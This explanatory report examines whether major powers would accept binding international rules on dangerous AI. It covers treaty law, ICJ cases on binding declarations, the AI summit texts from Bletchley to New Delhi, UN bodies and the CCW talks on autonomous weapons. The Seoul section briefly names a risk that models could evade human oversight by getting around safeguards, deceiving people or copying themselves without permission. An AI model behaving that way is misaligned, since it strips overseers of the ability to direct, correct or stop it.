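# Whether China and other major powers would join binding international agreements on dangerous AI

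## What makes an AI agreement binding

Since 2023, governments have endorsed many statements about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but almost none of these statements creates a legal duty. China, the United States and the European Union all endorsed the best known, the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which does not oblige them to do anything. It is much less clear whether the major powers would also accept rules that bind them under international law.

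The effect of an AI agreement depends on a few governments more than on the rest. Most of the companies that train frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at the time) are American, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, or Chinese, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A treaty that 150 other countries joined without the United States and China would miss nearly all of that work. Companies in the European Union train fewer such systems, but any company that wants to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants has to meet its rules, so the EU can influence foreign developers whether or not their governments agree. More countries matter in military AI, since a state can build dangerous weapons without a frontier model.

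### From negotiation to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making treaties. It took effect in January 1980 and has 119 parties, including China. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of the text as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Article 2 defines a treaty as an international agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its name and whether it consists of one document or several.

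Negotiators first agree on a text and adopt it, which fixes the wording. Article 9 allows an international conference to adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority unless the participants choose another rule. Some disarmament forums have chosen consensus, which lets a single state block a text. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, works this way.

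Under Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign a treaty for their country without proof of authority. Technology ministers, who often attend AI summits, normally need a document called "full powers", unless the states concerned have shown that they intend to do without one.

Signing a major treaty usually does not bind a country, although the states involved can agree that it will. After signing, the government seeks domestic approval. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify a treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. Once the treaty is approved, the government ratifies it by formally notifying the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding. A country that did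 not sign can join later through accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

A treaty may not be in force even after a state ratifies it. Many treaties take effect only after a set number of ratifications, and until then a state that has ratified is a "contracting State", not a "party". The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for example, requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council member states.

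Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty is limited, and a state can easily end it by making clear that it does not intend to join. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in 2000, and in 2002 it sent the United Nations a short letter saying that it would not become a party and had no legal obligations from its signature.

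Article 26 requires parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith, a principle lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept). Article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. Governments can still lawfully limit their obligations in two ways.

A state can limit what it agrees to by making a reservation, a statement when it signs or joins a treaty that excludes or changes certain provisions for itself. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits reservations unless the treaty rules them out or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. A government might join a treaty on frontier AI but exempt its armed forces. That could be acceptable if the treaty is mainly about commercial developers, but probably not if it is meant to cover every developer of dangerous systems.

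A party may also withdraw from a treaty, either as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the other parties. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless they meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and then they must give twelve months' notice. Arms control treaties usually do have an exit clause. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019, six months after giving Russia notice. A binding AI treaty would likely have a similar clause, so the other parties would have some months of warning before a withdrawal but no guarantee that every party would stay.

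### Why "binding declaration" is an ambiguous phrase

A "binding declaration" may be a treaty that is titled a declaration. China and Britain settled the return of Hong Kong in a Joint Declaration of 1984, which they ratified and registered with the United Nations as a treaty. The phrase may also mean a public promise by one government alone. Politicians also use it for a commitment they consider morally serious but that has no legal force. Lawyers tell these apart by looking at what the governments intended, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, has sometimes found an intention to be bound where readers might not expect it.

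In 1973 Australia sued France over nuclear tests in the atmosphere above the South Pacific. France refused to appear. During 1974 French officials announced that the current series of atmospheric tests would be the last. The president's office said so in a June communiqué, the president repeated it at a July press conference, and the foreign and defence ministers followed in the autumn. An early diplomatic note had included the qualification "in the normal course of events". In October the defence minister acknowledged leaving those words out when someone pointed out the omission.

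In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held that a public statement binds a state if the state intends to be bound. The statement need not be in writing, and no other government has to accept it or offer anything in return. The Court considered the French statements as a whole and concluded that France could not arbitrarily reconsider them. It disagreed with Australia's attorney-general, who had told the Australian Senate that his country had received nothing that legally protected it from further tests.

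Not every remark a leader makes about AI could have the same effect. The Court also held that statements limiting a state's freedom of action should be read narrowly. France had said which activity it would end and when. A president who says that AI must stay under human control has specified neither, so a court would probably find no legal commitment.

Joint texts raise the same problem, and a case between Qatar and Bahrain shows how informal such a text can be. The two Gulf states had long disputed several islands and a maritime boundary, with Saudi Arabia as mediator. At a regional summit in Doha in December 1990, the three countries' foreign ministers signed minutes of their talks. According to the minutes, Saudi mediation would continue until May 1991, after which the parties could take the matter to the ICJ. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record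 of a meeting. Its foreign minister stated that he had meant to sign a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty on territory needed a law to take effect.

In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held by fifteen votes to one that minutes signed by the two countries' foreign ministers were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had not intended to conclude a treaty, but the Court declined to consider his intentions because he had signed a text listing commitments his government had accepted, some of them for immediate application. Qatar's six-month delay in registering the minutes with the United Nations did not change the result. States cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before a United Nations body, but the treaty remains valid between them. A joint statement after a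 US–China summit that set out, with dates, what the two sides had "agreed" on AI could therefore in principle bind both of them, even if no legislature had seen it.

A document that looks like a treaty may also not be binding. Gabon relied on a "Convention" that it said its president and Equatorial Guinea's had signed at Bata in 1974. The text had ten articles and a preamble about settling the countries' borders definitively, and the United Nations had published it in its treaty series. The International Court of Justice found, by fourteen votes to one, that it was not a treaty in force between them. The summary of the Court's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands* (2025) gives the reasons. Neither country had ever carried out the text, and neither mentioned it when they negotiated between 1979 and 2003 over the issues it supposedly settled.

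These judgments are hard to reconcile on how much later conduct matters. In 1994 the judges would not let it outweigh the text, while in 2025 decades of later conduct largely decided the case. This is probably because the documents differed. The Doha minutes recorded firm commitments, whereas the Bata text made important undertakings depend on future agreements, and the Court had almost no record of how it came about. Some lawyers also doubt that the 2025 judgment applies widely. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports that members of the International Law Commission (ILC), the United Nations body of legal experts that helps develop and clarify international law, urged caution because the real question had been whether the Bata text was a treaty or merely a draft of one.

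Governments that want to avoid such arguments can state in the text whether they intend it to be binding. In 2026 the Commission provisionally adopted a conclusion that an express statement that an agreement is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that "normally" allows for the possibility that other provisions, such as a clause on settling disputes, might contradict the statement. Some members wanted the statement to create a legal presumption, and others resisted. Several also warned against inferring that a text without such a statement must be binding.

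Some texts mix binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova cites two regional codes against piracy and other crime at sea. The Yaoundé Code of Conduct disclaims legal force except for its provision on mutual assistance, and the Jeddah Amendment does the same except for its provision on consultations. The Commission's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, had held that a single binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, but he has now promised to address these cases separately. A similar mix could suit AI, with a political declaration that binds states only to consult after a serious incident.

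### What breaking a commitment costs

Commitments on AI can take several forms, set out below from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What it usually creates | What a state risks by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' oral understanding | A personal assurance, often with no agreed text | The other leader's trust, though each side can dispute what they agreed |
| Political declaration | A published promise without legal force | Criticism from the other endorsers; leaving requires no notice |
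| UN General Assembly resolution | A recommendation to all member states | Criticism from a wider group; a state that voted against it has promised nothing |
| Treaty without inspection | A legal duty | A duty to stop and repair the harm, and the right of others to suspend the treaty after a serious breach, provided that they discover it |
| Treaty with inspection | A legal duty, plus a duty to give inspectors access or data | The same consequences, with a better chance of discovery and an official finding |

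The order is only a rough guide. A spoken promise can sometimes bind, as the French case shows. A state can also break a treaty with few consequences. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has had no inspection system since it took effect in 1975, but it secretly ran a large weapons programme that violated the convention. Moscow acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

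International courts have limited power to enforce an agreement. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and Britain is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council with a standing acceptance. Each of the five permanent members can also veto enforcement measures by the Council. France's behaviour in the 1970s suggests how a major power may treat an adverse ruling. In June 1973 the Court ordered France, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia. Australia then told the Court about two further series of French tests, which it called a clear and deliberate breach. The Court's final judgment imposed no penalty.

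In an agreement between the United States and China, the strongest deterrent to cheating would probably be the other side's response. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if one party to a two-country treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A government that secretly exceeded a limit on training AI systems would risk that its rival would stop observing the limit too, but this risk deters cheating only to the extent that the rival can detect it. Verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance, therefore matters at least as much as legal status.

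Political declarations can still have legal consequences. They may influence how lawyers interpret an existing treaty, contribute to customary law or prepare the way for a new treaty, according to the Commission members whose views Santalova summarises. Two members, from Viet Nam and China, observed that a non-binding text can also restate duties that states already have. For example, if a declaration on military AI repeats the rule against attacking civilians, a government that attacks civilians still breaks the law, even though the declaration itself is not binding.

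### Four dangers that call for different rules

"Dangerous AI" covers several problems, and a rule that addresses one may do nothing about another.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Rules to prevent it would apply mainly to the companies that build frontier systems, for instance by requiring testing or limiting training. Every government has a reason to want its own developers to be careful, but each may also fear that caution will let a rival take the lead.

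Misuse means using an AI system that works as intended to cause harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons, with or without AI, so the main gap is in rules requiring companies to keep their models from helping private groups make them. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder because governments want to stop criminals from using tools that their own intelligence services use.

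An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A rule on such weapons would directly constrain the armed forces, and a government that expects a military advantage from the weapons has an obvious reason to refuse it.

The last danger is AI in nuclear command, the systems through which a state detects an attack, advises its leaders and transmits launch orders. A false warning or an automated decision could start a nuclear war. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding was oral and included no means of checking compliance, and each government reported it in its own account of the meeting.

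The Biden administration gave this assurance about human control over nuclear use while opposing a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The two positions were consistent, because human control over nuclear use was already American policy, while a weapons treaty might have ruled out systems that the Pentagon wanted to develop. So a government's position on one of these dangers is weak evidence of what it would accept on the others.

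## Which governments endorsed the AI declarations of 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments agreed on five non-binding political declarations on civilian AI at summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The European Union endorsed all five, the United States and the United Kingdom four each, and China three. In the same years, the United Nations General Assembly adopted several resolutions on civilian AI. Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings, where the major powers' endorsements follow a different pattern.

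### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government organised the first summit, on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the summit's declaration, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not list Russia.

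The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both endorsed, warns that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The risks it lists include deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By endorsing the declaration, China accepted in writing that misuse and loss of control are both serious dangers.

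The promises are much weaker than the warning. The governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of frontier AI. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop national policies, while accepting that their approaches might differ. They also supported an international network of safety research. They set no deadline and no limit on development, and they assigned no one to check what each government did.

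The declaration says that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but it does not ask them to submit models to anyone. Some accounts make it sound stricter. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the declaration as calling on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing. The more practical results came from separate decisions that governments announced at the summit. The United States and Britain each said they would set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and a panel of international experts began work on a scientific report about frontier AI.

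### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced two texts on consecutive days. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU, meeting online, endorsed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the UK Government published. The ten were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting the next day, so its absence from the leaders' meeting was not a refusal.

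The leaders' text contains little about severe danger. It refers to a "broad range of risks" and takes note of safety commitments by AI companies. The leaders supported cooperation between their AI safety institutes and called for more international work on safety, innovation and inclusion. One of their stated aims was to "protect and promote democratic values", which China might have resisted if it had been present.

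On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU endorsed a longer and more specific text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed it, but China did not. The list is otherwise close to the one from Bletchley, though Brazil and Ireland also dropped out and Mexico and New Zealand joined.

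Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT* lists China among the countries that attended the ministerial session. China therefore probably had the chance to endorse the statement and did not take it, although the statement gives no reason for any country's absence from the list of endorsers.

The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help private groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley text had mentioned "issues of control" without describing them, so the ministers' description was a step towards defining risks that a regulator could test for.

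The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer took precautions. Their ambition was to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK Government press release, announced that 27 nations "commit to work together", but the statement itself uses only "plan" and "ambition". The ministers recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of risky frontier models developed in their countries. However, they mentioned setting up frameworks to manage risk only for models that are "commercially or publicly available", which excludes systems that a company or an army keeps to itself.

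### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-chaired the next summit and gave it a broader agenda. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers. China endorsed the text, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list.

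Most of the text is about access to AI, open models, competition, jobs and energy. Its short paragraph on safety mentions the earlier summits and the voluntary commitments that participants made there. The only specific risk that the endorsers promised to keep addressing was to the integrity of information. The text does not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

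The Paris text contains some practical measures, but they have little to do with dangerous AI. Nine countries launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The participants also backed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They repeated their support for the United Nations' planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI governance. A footnote limits the whole declaration to civilian uses.

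The British government explained its refusal several times, in nearly the same words. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March 2025, the technology minister Feryal Clark (2025) added that Britain had worked hard on the wording but could not reach agreement on all parts of it. Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated the spokesperson's explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July.

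The government's complaint about national security fits the declaration, which barely addresses the subject. It is less clear why wanting more on security would lead the government to reject a declaration it mostly agreed with. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to tell exactly what the government disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that it was following Washington, but UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the decision partly because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

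The Law Gazette reported that the American government did not give its reasons. The nearest thing to an explanation is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) quotes him telling delegates that he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. Vance also warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

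Vance's speech only partly explains the refusal, because the Paris text did not regulate any company. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) describes the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks, so his main target may have been the EU's own laws. He also called for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI technology rather than strangle it, according to Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025), so he did not reject international rules altogether. The United States may also have objected to the declaration's support for the new United Nations bodies, since it opposed one of them a year later.

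### New Delhi, February 2026

All four powers endorsed the declaration that closed India's AI Impact Summit. Russia did too, according to ThePrint (2026). The total rose as more governments endorsed it. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations on the day of publication, 21 February. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The page *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* on Vikaspedia, an Indian public information site, gives a total of 91 countries and organisations.

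The declaration has seven themes, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". They include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. One theme is secure and trusted AI, but none is specifically about catastrophic harm or loss of control. In the sentence Daily Sabah quotes, the endorsers presented security mainly as a foundation for "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". At Bletchley, governments had treated safety as a way to avoid disaster.

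Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the United States and China both supported the nonbinding declaration, which appeared a day later than expected. No government made a concrete commitment in New Delhi. The declaration lists voluntary initiatives, such as pooling research capacity, and Vikaspedia notes its emphasis on respect for national sovereignty.

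The American endorsement is not very surprising, because a text about growth and voluntary cooperation was close to what Vance had asked for in Paris. Britain's endorsement is harder to explain, because it had refused the Paris text a year earlier for lacking practical clarity, and the new declaration had no concrete commitments. Britain may have won changes it cared about in the negotiations. It may also have found it easier to endorse a text that the United States accepted.

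### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly's 193 members include many countries that were not represented at the first AI summits. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July 2024 it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. It adopted both by consensus, without a vote, and the United States and China each supported the other's resolution. Both resolutions exclude military uses of AI.

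In August 2025 the Assembly, again without a vote, created the two bodies that the Paris declaration had mentioned. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes them as a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. Governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text of September 2024, to set them up. The resolution gives both bodies a mandate, but no country has to follow their advice.

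Secretary-General António Guterres chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and write an annual report that assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but they cannot inspect laboratories or set rules.

The United States nevertheless opposed their appointment. It asked for a recorded vote on 12 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and argued that the panel went beyond what the UN should be doing. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to two. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* names Paraguay as the other country against and Tunisia and Ukraine as the two that abstained. China, Britain and the EU countries were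 therefore not among the opponents. The other 72 members of the Assembly did not vote, so the result is stronger evidence of American isolation than of worldwide support.

The vote took place nine days before the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The US government was evidently willing to endorse a broad text on AI that month, but not to support a standing UN body.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, produced a summary. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the recurring themes were unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. CADE counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) puts the number of countries at more than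 170 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026).

Wide attendance did not lead to new commitments. A co-chairs' summary is the chairs' own account of a discussion, so governments do not have to endorse it. By contrast, the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain had signed the minutes that bound their countries. The Dialogue's value more likely lies in keeping countries in contact. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, consider it a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation shrink.

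### What the endorsements have in common

The table shows what each power did. For the UN resolutions, the EU column refers to the EU's member states, because the EU has no vote in the General Assembly.

| Text | Date | China | United States | EU | United Kingdom | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Nov 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| US-led UN resolution | Mar 2024 | Joined consensus | Led | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | No |
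| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | Not invited | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |
| China-led UN resolution | Jul 2024 | Led | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | No |
| Paris declaration | Feb 2025 | Endorsed | Declined | Endorsed | Declined | No |
| UN resolution creating the panel and Dialogue | Aug 2025 | No vote taken | No vote taken | No vote taken | No vote taken | No duty on states, but creates two UN bodies |
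| UN vote on the panel's members | Feb 2026 | Did not oppose | Against | Did not oppose | Did not oppose | No duty on states, but fills the panel |
| New Delhi declaration | Feb 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed | No |

None of the texts in the table would have made a government stop or change an AI project. A sceptic could conclude from the last column that major powers endorse any text that requires no sacrifice from them, and the endorsements are consistent with this. But the table cannot prove it, because none of these meetings offered the powers a text requiring a sacrifice that they could refuse.

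The refusals are a problem for sceptics who think endorsing a non-binding declaration means little. The Paris declaration would have placed no legal obligations on the United States or Britain, but both declined to sign it. The UN panel requires nothing of Washington except that it tolerate an annual report. The same American president was in office when the United States refused to sign in Paris and when it endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, and neither text obliged him to do anything.

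Governments probably also consider the political risks of an endorsement. A government that endorses a text supports the agenda and institutions in it, and critics can later quote the text against that government. The United States would have backed a larger role for the UN by endorsing the Paris declaration. If China had endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, it would have accepted that governments should promote outside evaluations of their own developers' riskiest models. These explanations are plausible, but they are easy to construct in hindsight, and neither government has confirmed them.

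The wording on danger has generally been weaker in declarations with more endorsers. About 30 governments accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, while the texts from Paris and New Delhi, with 60 to 90 endorsers, concentrate on access and growth. The Seoul texts fit this pattern less well, because the smallest group, the ten countries and the EU in the leaders' session, produced a vaguer text on danger than the 27 countries and the EU whose ministers met the next day.

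The effect of the group's size is also hard to separate from the effect of the host's aims. Britain called its summit to discuss safety. South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and French officials told CSIS in advance that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. India wanted to spread the benefits of AI to more countries. The American government also changed during this period. Five summit texts are too few to show how much each of these changes mattered, and a small summit with a different host might also have produced weak language.

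Bletchley and the Seoul ministerial meeting are the most useful to compare because they were six months apart and had almost the same number of endorsers. China endorsed the Bletchley text, which described the danger in more alarming terms, but not the Seoul text, in which ministers began to specify which capabilities would be too risky and who should test for them. This is a single case, and China may have had unrelated reasons, but it suggests that negotiators could find it easier to agree with Beijing on how serious the danger is than on how outsiders should evaluate Chinese models.

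## Military AI: votes, vetoes and the talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike the AI summits, the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) could lead to a treaty, so governments have had to say more clearly which rules they would refuse. The CCW's 128 parties include China, the United States, Russia, India, Israel and the larger European countries.

### How one state can block a text

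The CCW is a short framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons. The existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others, as the Turkish outlet A News explains. Each country chooses which protocols to accept, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that accepted it.

But before any country can consent to the protocol, the CCW's parties have to adopt it by consensus. A government that dislikes a draft can let it pass, demand changes in return for not objecting, or block it. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report published by WAMC, says any deal under this rule was likely to contain only the modest terms that every country could accept.

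One likely reason a state would block a protocol, rather than simply decline to join it, is that the protocol would affect the state even if it stayed out. Other governments would judge its weapons by the new standard, which could contribute to customary law over time.

The parties must also agree by consensus on procedure, including the agenda and the mandates of expert groups. One party can therefore hold up talks on weapons over an unrelated dispute, as Russia has done.

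### From expert meetings to agreed elements

The parties to the CCW held expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The CCW's Review Conference, which normally meets every five years, could have started treaty negotiations in 2021, but Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that resistance from Russia, the United States and others prevented this. The American delegation said even then that it preferred a non-binding text.

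In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific mandate, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept the wording.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, combined governments' proposals into a draft in 2024. Diplomats called it the "rolling text" because he kept revising it. The group met formally for 30 days over three years. In its last week, most countries supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed changes and deletions, according to a Reuters report in Military Times, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). The United States also formally asked at least six governments to support its position.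 One diplomat took this as a sign that it was trying to reach consensus.

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, and In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. His summary appears in a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirm that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to them. They call for control and human judgment to ensure the weapons are used in line with that law, and include measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

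Delegates who wanted stronger rules listed provisions that had been cut from the final text. Brazil was sorry to lose the requirements that weapons be reliable and predictable and that people be able to trace what the weapons did. Ireland regretted the removal of new legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. Norway had wanted a human to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, noted that the text also no longer included bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

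Austria blamed a few delegations for making fundamental changes at the last minute. The Reuters report points to the United States and Russia, but neither account shows which country removed which passage.

China, Russia and the United States did, however, all join the consensus on the elements, which include an agreed description of these weapons. The American delegate said that such a description had "long eluded us" and praised the passages on human judgment. The elements create no legal duty, but they give a future negotiation a common starting point.

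### What the Review Conference agreed

The group left the next step to the Review Conference in Geneva, planned for 16 to 20 November 2026. During the group's last session, Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African parties, had supported negotiations. The ICRC's delegate told the preparatory meeting that the group's old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible step was to create the instrument.

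Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

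The parties agreed only after 4 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, to give the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. The group is to develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or take another legal form. The conference did not authorise treaty negotiations.

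The agreed length was the one the president had proposed, and the result left open the question that most divided the parties. The United States did not get the five years it wanted or an assurance that the text would be non-binding. The parties did not commit to a treaty either, although Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of one during the conference.

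Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument is "still open", according to A News. Campaigners were more critical. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

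Both descriptions are fair. The group previously had to identify elements of an instrument and now has to write one, but any party can still block a binding instrument in 2028. A CCW protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it, so a treaty by this route is unlikely to bind any state before 2029.

Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as a group of governments did in the 1990s to conclude a ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that ban. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly as a forum for autonomous weapons, since one country cannot block a majority there. At the preparatory meeting, Singapore's delegate gave the main objection, that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned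 against splitting the work between forums.

The mine ban partly answers Singapore's objection, because it has influenced some governments outside it. It is less clear that a ban on autonomous weapons would do the same. Inspectors can recognise a stockpile of mines, but a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

### What the powers wanted

**Russia** obstructed the conference, but mainly over who could speak. Its objections to observers had already forced an entire annual meeting into informal session in November 2023, according to *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. In September 2026 Russia's delegate complained that observers had made "politicized" accusations against parties in 2022 and 2023, and argued that the rules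 gave observers no automatic right to speak, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting's first session.

Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, an AFP report, says that Russia wanted to stop the EU, one of these observers, from denouncing the war in Ukraine. On 16 November Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Several formal meetings were cancelled that week because of Russia's objections, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports. The procedural disputes also prevented the conference from formally reviewing how countries carry out the convention.

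Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on the weapons. It wanted each state to decide how humans should control its weapons, and the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Yet Russia did not veto the September report or the November mandate, so its fight over observers is weak evidence that it would have blocked every text.

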